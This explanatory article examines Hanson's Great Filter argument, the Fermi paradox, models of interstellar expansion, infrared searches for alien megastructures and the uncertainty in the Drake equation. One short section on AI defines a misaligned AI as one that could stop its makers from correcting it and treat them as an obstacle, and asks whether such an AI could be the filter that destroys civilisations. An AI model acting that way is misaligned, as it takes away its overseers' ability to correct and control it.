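# The Great Filter argument and what it implies about the risks of advanced AI

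## What is the Great Filter argument?

The Great Filter is whatever makes it extremely improbable that lifeless matter gives rise to a civilisation that expands through space and lasts. The economist Robin Hanson coined the term in the 1990s. Astronomers see no sign of any other civilisation, on Earth or in the sky, yet the visible universe holds about 10^22 stars, many of them billions of years older than the Sun. If even a minute share of those stars had produced a civilisation that kept spreading, we should see signs of it by now. Hanson therefore concludes that lifeless matter almost always fails at some step before producing such a civilisation. Humanity has completed some of the steps, but the argument does not establish whether the filter lies behind us or ahead.

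### Fermi, Hart, Tipler and Brin

The puzzle behind the Great Filter argument is older than the term. In the summer of 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi was having lunch at Los Alamos with Emil Konopinski, Edward Teller and Herbert York when he abruptly asked where everybody was. The others laughed because they understood at once that he meant extraterrestrials. Eric Jones of Los Alamos National Laboratory wrote to the three surviving companions in 1984 and printed their letters in *Where Is Everybody?* (1985). York, who remembered the most, recalled that Fermi went through the chances of an earthlike planet, of life on it, of something like humans, and of high technology that lasts, and concluded that visitors should have come long ago and many times. York also thought Fermi had explained their absence by suggesting that interstellar flight might be impossible or never worth the effort, or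 that technological civilisations might not last long enough to achieve it, but he told Jones to discount this part of his memory.

The phrase "Fermi paradox" came much later. Gray (2016), in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, found no printed use of it before 1977, and argues that Fermi doubted interstellar travel but never questioned the existence of aliens. The dating is solid, but Gray's account of Fermi's beliefs is less certain because it relies on the remarks that York called hazy.

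The modern form of the argument begins with the astrophysicist Michael Hart. In *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, Hart (1975) started from the observation that no beings from space live on Earth now, which he called "Fact A", and considered possible explanations. He rejected distance because he calculated that a ship could reach a tenth of the speed of light, and brake again, on about nine times its own weight in nuclear fuel. Colonies that sent out colonies at that speed would cross most of the Galaxy in 650,000 years, or about twice that if each paused between voyages for as long as a voyage takes. The Galaxy is some ten billion years old, so a shortage of time would explain Fact A only if the first starfaring species had appeared less than about two million years before us. Hart also rejected explanations based on how aliens behave, such as that they prefer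 contemplation or blow themselves up, because these would have to hold for every species at every period of its history. An explanation that worked 90 per cent of the time would still leave colonists. He concluded that we are probably the first civilisation in the Galaxy.

In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler replaced Hart's settlers with self-replicating probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves from local material and send them onward. Gray quotes Tipler's estimate that such a machine, with roughly human intelligence and the rockets of the day, could explore or colonise the Galaxy in under 300 million years. Tipler (2007), in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, gives a shorter estimate. A probe takes 40,000 years to reach the nearest star, makes several copies of itself out of asteroids, and launches them at further stars, where they repeat the process until every system in the Galaxy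 has a probe, within 100 million years. At a tenth of light speed, this would take a few million years. The senders need to build only one probe. Using probes removes much of what made Hart's picture seem far-fetched, such as crews who live and die in transit, but it makes the argument depend on artificial intelligence.

*The Great Silence* (Brin, 1983) gave a name, still in use, to the observed absence of any sign of extraterrestrial civilisations, on Earth or in the sky. The Great Silence covers more than Hart's Fact A, which concerned only the absence of extraterrestrials on Earth.

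### Hanson's nine steps

Hart and Tipler had drawn a conclusion about aliens: there are none. Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, an essay that he first wrote in 1996, turned the same evidence on humanity. He laid out the path from dead matter to a civilisation that fills the sky as nine steps:

1. the right star system, including organic compounds
2. something that reproduces, such as RNA
3. simple single-celled life
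4. complex single-celled life
5. sexual reproduction
6. multi-celled life
7. tool-using animals with big brains
8. where we are now
9. a "colonization explosion"

The list is not meant to be complete. Hanson noted that if life could reach the stars by some other, very different route, the problem would get worse, because every route would then have to be nearly impassable.

Hanson used "colonisation explosion" to mean an expansion at close to the speed of light, first through the Galaxy and then through the universe, that only another such expansion could stop. He gave our descendants a better than one in a thousand chance of starting one within a million years. This wouldn't require most of them to want to expand, because as long as a society lets some members leave, those who leave and multiply end up holding most of the territory. The same has happened with living things on Earth whenever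 a new niche opened. He also expected the results to be visible, since colonists would put collectors around stars, take planets apart and perhaps rebuild galaxies. Yet astronomers have had great success in explaining what they see by lifeless physical processes alone. Critics dispute both that expansion is inevitable and that we would have noticed it.

If we accept both of Hanson's claims for now, the views of biologists and technologists conflict. Biologists have plausible accounts of how life got through each of the early steps, and none makes its step look wildly unlikely. Technologists have an equally plausible account of how a species like ours goes on to reach other planets and the stars. Together, these accounts predict a universe full of expanding civilisations. The universe looks empty, so at least one step must be far less probable than it appears. If the biologists are right,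 an improbable step must lie ahead of us, and the technologists are wrong. Hanson concluded that the easier our past turns out to have been, "the bleaker our future chances probably are".

### The arithmetic

The reasoning comes down to one multiplication. Let *N* be the number of places where the process could have started, and let *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on be the chance of passing each step for a world that has passed all the earlier ones. Then the expected number of expanding civilisations is *N* times the product of those chances, and the Great Silence requires that

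$$N \times p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_k \lesssim 1$$

The count covers only our past light cone, the places and times from which light could have reached us by now. We could not see an expansion that began outside it, however large it had grown.

The limit is "not much above one" rather than zero because an expected number of one or two is compatible with observing none. If the expected number were ten and the worlds were independent of each other, the chance of seeing no expansion would be e^−10, or about one in 22,000. Seeing no expansion sets only an upper limit, so the true figure could be far below one, and the filter correspondingly larger.

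Hanson put the number of stars at about 10^22. To account for it he counted eleven steps, a different tally from the nine in his list. Nine or so are difficult biological transitions that he inferred from the fossil record. To these he added getting the right sort of planet around the right sort of star and, at the end, a civilisation not destroying itself soon after it arises. Suppose that each of the eleven lets through one case in a hundred:

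$$10^{22} \times \left(\tfrac{1}{100}\right)^{11} = 10^{22} \times 10^{-22} = 1$$

Eleven hurdles, none of them outlandish taken singly, are together enough to empty the sky. (In the body of the essay Hanson speaks of a billion trillion stars, which is 10^21. The discrepancy would change the answer from 1 to 0.1 and matters little to an argument with such large uncertainties elsewhere.)

"One in a hundred" means different things for different steps. For a one-off event, such as a planet forming in the right place, it means that one per cent of cases succeed. But evolution can keep trying at a transition such as the origin of sex for as long as the planet stays habitable. For a step like that, Hanson translated the figure into an expected wait of about thirty billion years, a hundred times the 0.3 billion years he took to be the usual gap between such steps on Earth.

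He did not claim that the difficulty is spread evenly, and one step might account for nearly all of it. But if it is spread evenly, the last of the eleven steps, our own survival, also has a one in a hundred chance.

### Why one civilisation per galaxy is still too many

People often respond to the argument by suggesting that intelligent life arises only about once per galaxy, and that we are the one case in ours. This would answer Hart's argument, which concerned only this Galaxy, but in orders of magnitude it goes only about halfway towards answering Hanson's. The Galaxy has around 10^11 stars, so a universe of 10^22 stars contains the equivalent of 10^11 such galaxies. One civilisation in each makes a hundred billion civilisations that had the chance to expand, and something must still explain why none from another galaxy has reached us.

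If probes can cross a galaxy, the distance between galaxies does little to weaken the argument. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, calculated how far such probes would spread in an expanding universe. His model has three inputs: how often a galaxy launches a self-propagating expansion, how fast the expansion's front moves, and when in cosmic history launches become possible. If fronts move at a tenth of light speed and launches are possible from 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, roughly one launch per million galaxies is enough to fill half the universe by today. Ten times that rate fills more than 99.9 per cent of it. If fronts move at nearly the speed of light, one launch per billion galaxies is enough to fill half. One launch per galaxy would therefore be about a million times the rate needed to fill half the universe, even with the slower probes.

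Kipping's figures also show how much the size of the filter depends on probe speed. One launch per million galaxies is about one per 10^17 stars, so if probes are slow, the required filter is about 100,000 times smaller than in Hanson's estimate, which assumed expansion at close to light speed. The model is deliberately crude and assumes that an occupied galaxy stays occupied and stops producing observers like us. A reader who rejects those assumptions can reject the thresholds, but they would need a very large correction to make one launch per galaxy plausible.

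### Past filter and future filter

The steps divide at the point where we stand. The past filter is the part of the Great Filter that lies in steps life on Earth has already passed, and the future filter is the part that lies between a civilisation like ours and lasting expansion through space. Since the product of all the steps has a ceiling, whatever the past does not account for, the future must. On Hanson's figure for the number of stars the trade looks like this:

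| Share of stars that produce a civilisation at our stage | Number of such civilisations among 10^22 stars | Highest chance of expanding that the silence allows each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10^22 | about 1 | no limit |
| 1 in 10^20 | about 100 | about 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 10^16 | about 1 million | about 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 10^11 (one per galaxy) | about 100 billion | about 1 in 100 billion |

In the top row, humanity is a rare exception, and the silence is no evidence against its prospects. In the bottom row, we are one of a hundred billion civilizations and will almost certainly never spread beyond our home, or will disappear. We can't tell from the silence alone which row is right, so we need evidence about biology, planets and the hazards of technology.

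Hanson's own view was fairly hopeful. He expected most of the filter to lie in the biological evolution of life and intelligence, which he thought the least understood part of the path. He found social explanations weak for a reason close to Hart's: a tendency to self-destruction would have to be extremely reliable to account for much of the filter. He thought it possible, though unlikely, that war or ecological ruin lets only one world in a million past our stage, and even that would account for only six of the 22 powers of ten. He knew he was attributing most of the filter to a field other than his own, and he criticised astronomers for doing the same when they claim that advanced beings lose the urge to colonise. He wrote that there was "ample room for disagreement" with his allocation.

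### The puzzle about AI

A factor of a million may be a small part of the filter, but a one in a million chance of survival would be a catastrophe for the species that faced it. The argument therefore bears on existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Examples include a nuclear war that killed everyone and a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. A future filter could also be less violent. Hanson allowed that travel between the stars might be impossible in practice, in which case humanity could do well enough around its own Sun.

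Two ideas about AI help explain where such a danger might come from. An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in machine intelligence caused by AI systems improving AI systems. Each generation is better than the last at designing its successor, so progress may become too fast for people to supervise. This is different from Hanson's colonisation explosion, although one might lead to the other. A misaligned AI pursues goals its makers did not intend and would reject. In a weak system this is a defect to fix, but a system much more capable than its makers might stop them from fixing it and treat them as an obstacle.

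For a misaligned AI to be the future filter, it would have to destroy nearly every civilisation that builds it and then, in nearly every case, fail to spread into space. The first condition seems plausible, because any civilisation at our stage may well invent computers and so could face the same danger. The second is harder to meet, because an AI that destroyed its makers would still exist afterwards and have uses for matter and energy. If it spread, it would end the silence that the filter is meant to explain. In his own essay, Hanson named nuclear war and ecological collapse as disasters, but described intelligent machines as the likely colonists, light enough to send at great speed and able to reproduce on arrival. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, has a reference page on the Great Filter which concludes that an intelligence explosion is probably not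 the filter, because we see no trace of one in the sky.

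## How sure is it that no civilisation has spread through space?

The Great Filter argument relies on the Great Silence, the lack of any observed sign of alien civilisations, as evidence that no expanding civilisation has arisen where and when its light could have reached us by now. That inference is fair only if expansion is possible, at least one civilisation capable of it would expand, and we would notice the result. Serious doubt about any of these conditions reduces the size of the filter we should infer, possibly to nothing.

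### Crossing between galaxies

Humanity can't yet build anything that would settle another star system. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) therefore worked from known physics and assumed that people will eventually be able to copy whatever nature does and that they can automate any task. Nature already makes small self-replicators. An acorn, for example, weighs about a gram and grows into a tree that produces more acorns. Armstrong and Sandberg took the mass of a machine that could land on an asteroid, mine it and copy itself to be 30 grams, including its AI. Their upper limit was 500 tonnes, the mass of a replicator that Robert Freitas designed in 1980 on very cautious assumptions.

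A fixed launcher, such as an electromagnetic gun, can launch the probe, but the probe has to carry the fuel it needs to stop. A probe with a fission rocket must weigh about 31 tonnes to bring 30 grams to rest from half the speed of light. The energy for the launches comes from the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power the mining of material for more collectors, which go into orbit around the Sun and beam back power for more mining. Even if it takes five years to turn rock into a working collector, this exponential growth uses up Mercury in 31 years. The result is a Dyson sphere, in practice a swarm of separate collectors that together catch much of a star's light.

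| Rocket for braking | Speed | Mass of probe at launch | Galaxies in reach | Launch time, 30 g replicator | Launch time, 500 t replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% of light speed | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The launch times are how long it would take to send probes to every galaxy in reach using the swarm's entire output. The probe masses are for the 30-gram replicator. Armstrong and Sandberg also ran the calculation backwards to count the galaxies from which someone could have reached us. There are about 2.6 million if they travelled at half the speed of light and started two billion years ago, and 388 million if they travelled at 99 per cent of the speed of light and started five billion years ago.

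They consider rocket efficiency and dust the weakest parts of the design. At these speeds a grain of dust can destroy a probe, so the number of probes needed rises exponentially with the amount of dust. They calculate that about 31 of the fastest probes must be launched for one to reach the most distant galaxies safely. Ten times as much dust would raise that to nearly 10^15. They concede that it would then be hard to get beyond the Local Group, the small cluster of galaxies that includes ours.

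Nobody has built a self-replicating probe either. Borgue and Hein (2020), in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, sketched a small probe based on current and near-term technology and estimated that it could reproduce 70 per cent of its own mass. It would bring its microchips from home, so a fleet of these probes would stop growing when the chips ran out. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) suggests that probes don't need to copy themselves perfectly, and that partial copying, repair, scavenging and spare parts would be enough if mature sites occasionally launched new probes. Some of those sites would still have to be able to make every part. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, expects people to master self-replication soon, perhaps before they have engines that could carry replicators to the stars.

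How long humans would take to learn to spread through space hardly matters, because even a million years is very short on a scale of billions. An obstacle to spreading could explain the silence only if no civilisation could ever overcome it, and nobody has identified such an obstacle.

### How few launches would fill the universe

Kipping's model, discussed above, shows how much depends on travel between galaxies. The spawn rate, λ, is the number of expansions that begin per galaxy per billion years, and *u* is the speed of their fronts.

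Now pick any galaxy and count the expansions that began early enough and near enough to have reached it by today, including any that began inside it. Call the expected number *X*. If expansions begin at random and independently, the chance that none has arrived is e^−X, so the share of galaxies that are occupied is

$$f = 1 - e^{-X}$$

Half the universe is full when *X* is 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. A tenfold rise in the spawn rate multiplies *X* by ten, which is enough to make the universe 99.9 per cent full.

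For the real, expanding universe Kipping has to calculate *X* numerically, but he also gives a formula for a universe that does not expand:

$$X = \lambda T + \frac{\pi n u^3 \lambda}{3}\,T^4$$

Here *T* is the time since expansions became possible and *n* is the number of galaxies per unit volume. The first term counts expansions that began in the chosen galaxy, and the second counts arrivals from elsewhere. The second term grows so fast because the volume behind a front increases as the cube of the front's age, and adding up fronts of every age contributes another factor of *T*.

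Kipping takes *n* to be 0.01 galaxies per cubic megaparsec (a megaparsec is 3.26 million light years). A front at a tenth of light speed covers 30.7 megaparsecs in a billion years. If expansions became possible 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, *T* is 9.3 billion years, and

$$X = 9.3\,\lambda + \frac{\pi \times 0.01 \times 30.7^3}{3} \times 9.3^4\,\lambda \approx 2.3 \times 10^6\,\lambda$$

If *X* is 0.69, λ is about 3 × 10^−7 per galaxy per billion years, or one expansion for every 350,000 galaxies over the whole period. The full model gives 1.1 × 10^−7, or one per million galaxies. This is lower because galaxies used to be closer together, so an early front passed more of them than it would in a static universe. Even if the period starts much later, 7.3 billion years after the Big Bang, the full model gives only one expansion per 240,000 galaxies. *X* depends on the cube of the speed,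 so fronts ten times as fast, near the speed of light, reach the same *X* with a thousandth as many launches, or one per billion galaxies.

In the static calculation the first term, 9.3λ, is negligible beside the second. If every expansion stopped at the edge of its home galaxy, though, the first term would be all that was left, and half-filling would take about 0.7 launches per galaxy instead of one per several hundred thousand. Anyone who thinks intergalactic travel impossible can therefore discard most of the filter that Kipping's figures require, but would still owe an explanation for our own Galaxy. (Kipping also asks what our existence says about how full the universe is, which depends on disputed rules for counting observers.)

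### Would every civilisation hold back?

The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman published the best-known reply to Tipler in 1983. In a passage that Hanson quotes, they argued that a civilisation with nuclear weapons either destroys itself or stops being territorial and aggressive, so the survivors are the "least likely to engage in aggressive galactic imperialism". They also thought self-replicating probes were too dangerous for any prudent society to build, because unchecked copying would turn the Galaxy into some 10^47 machines within about 150 generations.

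Ellery answers that engineers could limit the number of generations, much as the body limits how often a cell divides, and could use error-correcting codes to stop the design from drifting. Such a limit could still allow exploration. If each probe makes two copies, 40 generations give about 10^12 machines, which is several for every star in the Galaxy but would use a negligible share of its matter. Sagan and Newman also imagined that some civilisations would build hunter probes to destroy other civilisations' replicators. Kipping reports that Duncan Forgan later modelled this and found that hunters do not generally reduce the replicator population much. Ellery similarly notes that in simple ecological models of predators and prey, populations rise and fall without dying out.

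Limits on growth could be a gentler form of restraint. In *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009), Haqq-Misra and Baum suggest that no intelligent civilisation can sustain exponential growth, so those that try it collapse and those that last grow slowly. This is plausible for a population that needs ever more land and food. It is less convincing as an explanation for the absence of probes, since a society of constant size could launch one that copies itself. Even slow growth may be too fast to explain why no civilisation has spread through the Galaxy. Armstrong and Sandberg cite estimates of 50 million to a billion years for settling its disc, even with fairly slow ships.

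Hart objected that explanations of this kind have to hold for practically every civilisation. Suppose a million civilisations have reached the point where they could expand, and each has a 99.99 per cent chance of never doing so. We would still expect 100 of them to expand, and if the civilisations are independent, the chance that none does is e^−100. For restraint to explain why none has expanded, it has to fail in fewer than about one in a million cases. Every faction within each civilisation also has to hold back for as long as that civilisation lasts. Armstrong and Sandberg list several kinds of faction that might not, including religious groups, people who think it good to create more happy lives, and dissidents who want to get beyond the reach of a government. Even a government with no interest in the stars might send probes ahead to stop its dissidents or rivals from claiming them.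 Kipping reports that in 2014 Wright and colleagues named the mistake of relying on universal choices the "monocultural fallacy".

The objection is weaker if few civilisations ever reached that point. With only ten, a 90 per cent chance of restraint in each would reduce the expected number of expansions to one. Restraint can therefore account for a small part of the filter, as Hanson accepts, but hardly for many powers of ten. The objection also does not apply to explanations that do not depend on choice. If the laws of physics ruled out travel between the stars, they would stop every civilisation, whatever it wanted. A danger inherent in a technology that every civilisation discovers could also stop them all.

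### Could we live in a gap?

Other civilisations may have spread through space without reaching us. In 1998 the physicist Geoffrey Landis modelled such expansion using percolation theory, the mathematics of how a liquid seeps through a porous material. In his model, each colony can reach a fixed number of neighbouring stars and has a fixed probability of settling them. Settlement dies out if that probability is low. At higher probabilities, it can spread a long way and still leave large empty regions, bordered by colonies that have lost interest in settling further. Earth might lie in one of these regions.

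In 2019, Jonathan Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues simulated how civilisations might spread among moving stars. The stars' motion carries settlements towards new targets, but settlements die after a limited time and some worlds are poor places to live. Settled clusters can therefore exist alongside regions that nobody has visited for a very long time. This explanation doesn't require every civilisation to make the same choice, so it avoids the objection that civilisations would not all behave alike.

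Kipping and Ellery reply that these are models of people looking for somewhere to live. A probe that needs only metal and energy can use almost any planetary system, so unsuitable worlds hinder it far less. Ellery also expects an exploration programme to search outward systematically until it has covered every star. Their reply is good if such probes are feasible and somebody sends them. Without them, slow settlement seems to deserve more weight than Kipping's simple model can give it.

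Also, a gap explains only Hart's observation that no one is here. Astronomers could still see large structures around stars in the settled regions and in other galaxies. The proposal therefore also requires that settlers leave their stars looking natural or die out before they build anything large.

### Hidden and sleeping civilisations

According to the zoo hypothesis, which John Ball proposed in 1973, advanced civilisations know we exist and hide from us. *Would contact with extraterrestrials benefit or harm humanity?* (2011) treats it as one of three answers to the Fermi paradox worth considering, along with the rarity of intelligence and the difficulty of rapid expansion. If the zoo hypothesis were true, the silence would not be evidence for or against a filter.

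A civilisation could plausibly keep a reserve, but hiding everything outside it would be much harder. Hanson argues that because our Galaxy looks like its neighbours, the reserve would have to include nearly all visible matter, an idea he calls the "common zoo". Its keepers would have to agree on how a reserve should look, though their messages would take millions of years to arrive, and they would have to catch every dissenter who wanted to make contact. A dissenter with the energy of one star could send an intermittent narrow-band signal that a civilisation like ours could detect from across the universe.

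Armstrong and Sandberg describe a version that does not need such agreement. One early civilisation seeds its region with probes that prevent anyone else from building probes, and gives them fixed instructions to stay quiet, so a single decision settles what happens across millions of galaxies. However, many of the galaxies we see are too far away for one such civilisation to have reached them by the time their light left. These galaxies also look natural, so they would need quiet probes of their own or no inhabitants at all. Still, no observation to date rules this version out for our neighbourhood. Whether an expanding AI would behave this way is a separate question.

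The aestivation hypothesis, named after the summer equivalent of hibernation, is the idea that other civilisations are waiting for the universe to cool. Sandberg, Armstrong and Milan Ćirković proposed it in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017). Erasing one bit of information takes at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *T* is the temperature of the surroundings and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. The radiation that fills space is now 2.7 degrees above absolute zero and will keep cooling as the universe expands. A civilisation that cares mainly about computation could therefore save its energy and perform up to 10^30 times as many erasures in the far future.

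Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel replied in 2019 that this gets the physics wrong. The calculation assumes that a computer can dispose of its entropy, or disorder, only by releasing heat into the background radiation. Today's universe is full of matter and energy that are far from maximum disorder, and a computer can transfer its entropy to those instead, at a rate of one bit for each bit erased. That rate is the same at any background temperature, which removes the main reason for sleeping until the universe cools. Even if the physics were right, the hypothesis would need almost every civilisation to prefer computation in the far future to anything it might do now.

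### What the searches have found

The remaining premise, that we would notice, is the one astronomers can test. Collectors that absorb starlight have to shed the same amount of energy as heat. At around room temperature they glow most strongly in the mid-infrared, near 10 micrometres, so astronomers look for stars and galaxies that are brighter than expected at those wavelengths. Most of the data come from WISE, a NASA satellite that mapped the whole sky in the infrared. Warm dust complicates the search because it glows at the same wavelengths.

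Searches of whole galaxies bear most directly on Hanson's argument. In 2015 Roger Griffith and colleagues examined about 100,000 extended sources, but because of ordinary dusty galaxies they could rule out only civilisations that capture at least half of a galaxy's starlight. Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, set upper limits on the waste heat from 19,617 galaxies by treating all the mid-infrared light from each as possible waste heat. For a typical galaxy the limit was 2 or 3 per cent of the starlight of a galaxy like ours. They conclude that at most 0.016 per cent of nearby galaxies, about one in 6,200, turn 21 per cent or more of that starlight into heat at 300 kelvin.

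The 0.016 per cent limit is less certain than it looks. It comes from the standard rule that if a search of *N* galaxies finds no such civilisation, the true share of galaxies with one is below about 3/*N* with 95 per cent confidence. A limit of 0.016 per cent corresponds to an *N* of about 18,600, so roughly a thousand galaxies in the sample had limits too loose to exclude such a civilisation. The calculation leaves them out instead of counting them as possible cases. Huang and colleagues also removed galaxies with the colours of starbursts or active black holes, though they acknowledge that an engineered galaxy could have the same colours. They found that the limits barely changed without this cut, but the method only sets upper limits, so it can't identify a real case among the bright galaxies it fails to rule out.

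Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, studied far fewer galaxies in much more detail. They fitted the light of 129 galaxies in 24 wavelength bands, from ultraviolet to mid-infrared, with models of the stars, dust and black holes in each. A swarm of collectors would dim the starlight and add a matching amount of heat, and the fit has to account for both. They tested the method on 1,419 copies of the data with artificial swarms added, which captured 0 to 50 per cent of the starlight. In galaxies that had stopped forming stars, they could detect swarms that captured as little as 4 or 5 per cent. In the real data, no galaxy fitted better with a swarm than without one. The sample is small, so this shows only that fewer than 2.6 per cent of galaxies have a civilisation that captures a quarter of the starlight.

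Galaxies near each other are not independent tests for a civilisation that spreads between galaxies, because a single expansion could reach many of them. Half of the galaxies in Huang's sample lie within about 280 million light years of us, and an expansion moving at a tenth of light speed would cross that distance in under three billion years. An old expansion that began among them would probably have reached most of them, and us. The surveys are therefore better evidence about civilisations that stay in their own galaxy than about how often expansions between galaxies begin in the universe at large.

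Radio surveys give another limit. *Artificial Broadcasts as Galactic Populations* (2025) concludes that at most about one in a million moderately large galaxies contains a radio beacon with power comparable to a whole galaxy's output. This limit applies only to civilisations that broadcast, whereas any civilisation would find it hard to avoid producing waste heat.

The most discussed search within our Galaxy is Project Hephaistos, based at Uppsala University. In 2024 the team searched about five million stars within 300 parsecs (about 1,000 light years) and found seven red dwarfs with unexplained infrared light. In one of the *Project Hephaistos* papers, Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) found that the stars themselves are ordinary and show none of the usual signs of youth that would accompany a dust disc around a new star.

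Distant background galaxies explain the excess infrared light from at least three of the seven candidates. WISE blurs together objects several arcseconds apart, so a dusty galaxy can look like part of a star in front of it. Radio observations had already traced the excess at candidate G to a galaxy with an active black hole. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, used the James Webb Space Telescope to observe candidates D and E, and found a distant galaxy within about one arcsecond of each star. Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, found strong evidence of contamination for B and C and weaker evidence for A. Only F has no obvious contaminant, but the same archival data showed none for D and E either. The sample of five million stars is about one in 20,000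 of those in the Galaxy. That is enough to reveal a civilisation that has enclosed many of the Galaxy's stars, but the sample could easily miss one that has enclosed only a handful.

Small alien objects in the Solar System are harder to rule out. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) notes that scientists have paid relatively little attention to alien artefacts there. Ellery thinks that traces of mining on asteroids would be hard to tell from the effects of natural processes, and proposes looking on the Moon for unusual isotope ratios that a nuclear reactor would have left. A dormant probe could also have escaped notice there. Finding one would prove that somebody had crossed interstellar space, which would refute Hart's claim that nobody came. We would still have to explain why neither its makers nor anyone else had filled the Galaxy with works that we could see.

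## Is an empty sky surprising at all?

An empty sky needs a special explanation only if we had good reason to expect other civilisations. That expectation depends on how we estimate their number, and the usual method makes their existence seem much more certain than it should, given what we know.

### The Drake equation

The astronomer Frank Drake devised that method in the early 1960s to organise the discussion at a scientific meeting. His equation gives *N*, the number of civilisations in the Galaxy that we could detect now:

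$$N = R_* \cdot f_p \cdot n_e \cdot f_l \cdot f_i \cdot f_c \cdot L$$

- *R*\* is the number of stars that form in the Galaxy each year
- *f*ₚ is the fraction of stars with planets
- *n*ₑ is the number of habitable planets around each such star
- *f*ₗ is the fraction of habitable planets on which life begins
- *f*ᵢ is the fraction of those on which intelligence evolves
- *f*꜀ is the fraction of intelligent species that become detectable
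- *L* is the average number of years for which they stay detectable

Multiplying the first six factors of the Drake equation gives the rate at which detectable civilisations appear. If one appears each year and each lasts 10,000 years, there are 10,000 at any time.

Astronomers now have fair estimates of the first three factors. The other four are largely guesswork, and people usually enter a single best guess for each. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) collected dozens of the resulting estimates of the number of civilisations in the Galaxy, which range from 0.0003 to 100 million.

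*Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (2026) points out that the total number of civilisations is a poor guide to what we should have detected, because it ignores how far away they are and because people have been listening for only about 60 years. This is a good reason not to conclude much from radio silence, but it matters less for Hanson's argument, which concerns civilisations that would have come here or visibly changed whole galaxies.

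### When the average misleads

Sandberg and colleagues object to using a single best guess for each factor, because that treats its value as completely certain. They use a toy example to show how badly this can mislead.

Suppose a star produces a civilisation only if nine conditions hold, and all we know about the probability of each is that it lies between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely. The best guess for each is 0.1. Multiplying the nine guesses gives one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have 100 civilisations. If one in a billion were the true figure, an empty galaxy would be a paradox, because the chance of finding no civilisations would be e^−100, or about 4 × 10^−44.

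If we draw each of the nine probabilities at random from its range, multiply them, and repeat this many times, the average number of civilisations is still 100, but the galaxy is empty in 21 per cent of draws. The average is high because a few draws produce thousands of civilisations, up to a maximum of 51,200. Only about 18 per cent of draws reach the average, and half give fewer than nine. An empty galaxy also doesn't require extreme values. If each of the nine probabilities is 0.06 instead of 0.1, which is well inside the range, the expected number falls from 100 to one.

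Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* (2018), a blog post about the paper, illustrates the point with a coin flip. God flips a coin and creates ten billion civilisations if it lands heads, or none besides ours if it lands tails. The expected number is five billion, but an empty sky should not surprise anyone, because it only means that the coin landed tails.

### The chance that we are alone

Sandberg and colleagues then did the same with the real equation, in two ways. In the first, they picked a published estimate of each of the seven factors at random, multiplied them, and repeated this many times. The average was 53 million civilisations in the Galaxy and the median was 100, but 30 per cent of the results were below one, which they count as our being alone in the Galaxy. In 10 per cent of cases the result was under 10^−10 per galaxy, low enough that we would be alone in the observable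 universe.

For the second version they chose a range for each factor themselves. Most of the ranges are modest. The lifespan *L*, for example, lies anywhere between 100 years and ten billion, with each power of ten equally likely. The exception is the origin of life. They treat it as a chemical accident that happens at some rate λ per unit of volume and time, so that a planet with a volume *V* of suitable material for a time *t* has a chance of producing life of

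$$f_l = 1 - e^{-\lambda V t}$$

The time could be ten million years or ten billion, depending on whether life can begin only in a rare geological period. The volume could vary by 20 powers of ten, because the chemistry might work throughout an ocean or only in thin films near geothermal heat. The rate λ is the least certain. If life began when a long molecule happened to form in the right sequence, the waiting time grows exponentially with the molecule's length, which nobody knows. Sandberg and colleagues compare this to protein folding. A protein that changed shape at random would take more than 10^200 times the age of the universe to reach the right one. Real proteins fold quickly because evolution has selected them for it, but nothing had evolved before life began.

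They therefore gave λ*Vt* a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on one origin of life per planet, with a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten. This gives half the probability to universes where most habitable planets produce life, and about a sixth to universes where fewer than one in 10^50 does. With this curve, the average is still 27 million civilisations in the Galaxy, but the median is 0.32. The chance that we are alone in the Galaxy is 52 per cent, and the chance that we are alone in the observable universe is 38 per cent.

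### What the silence changes

None of these figures takes the silence itself into account. To do that, Sandberg and colleagues used Bayes' rule, which lowers the probability of each combination of factors according to how badly it predicted what we see. The size of the change depends on what we think we have observed:

| Observation | Alone in the Galaxy | Alone in the observable universe | Median share of habitable planets with life | Median lifespan |
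|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 52% | 38% | 0.64 | 1 million years |
| No civilisation among 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% | 0.09 | 860,000 years |
| No civilisation within about 60 light years | 57% | 42% | 3 × 10^−6 | 450,000 years |
| No galaxy taken over among 100,000 | 66% | 54% | 4 × 10^−19 | 900,000 years |
| Nobody has settled our part of the Galaxy | 99.6% | 85% | 3 × 10^−38 | 1 million years |

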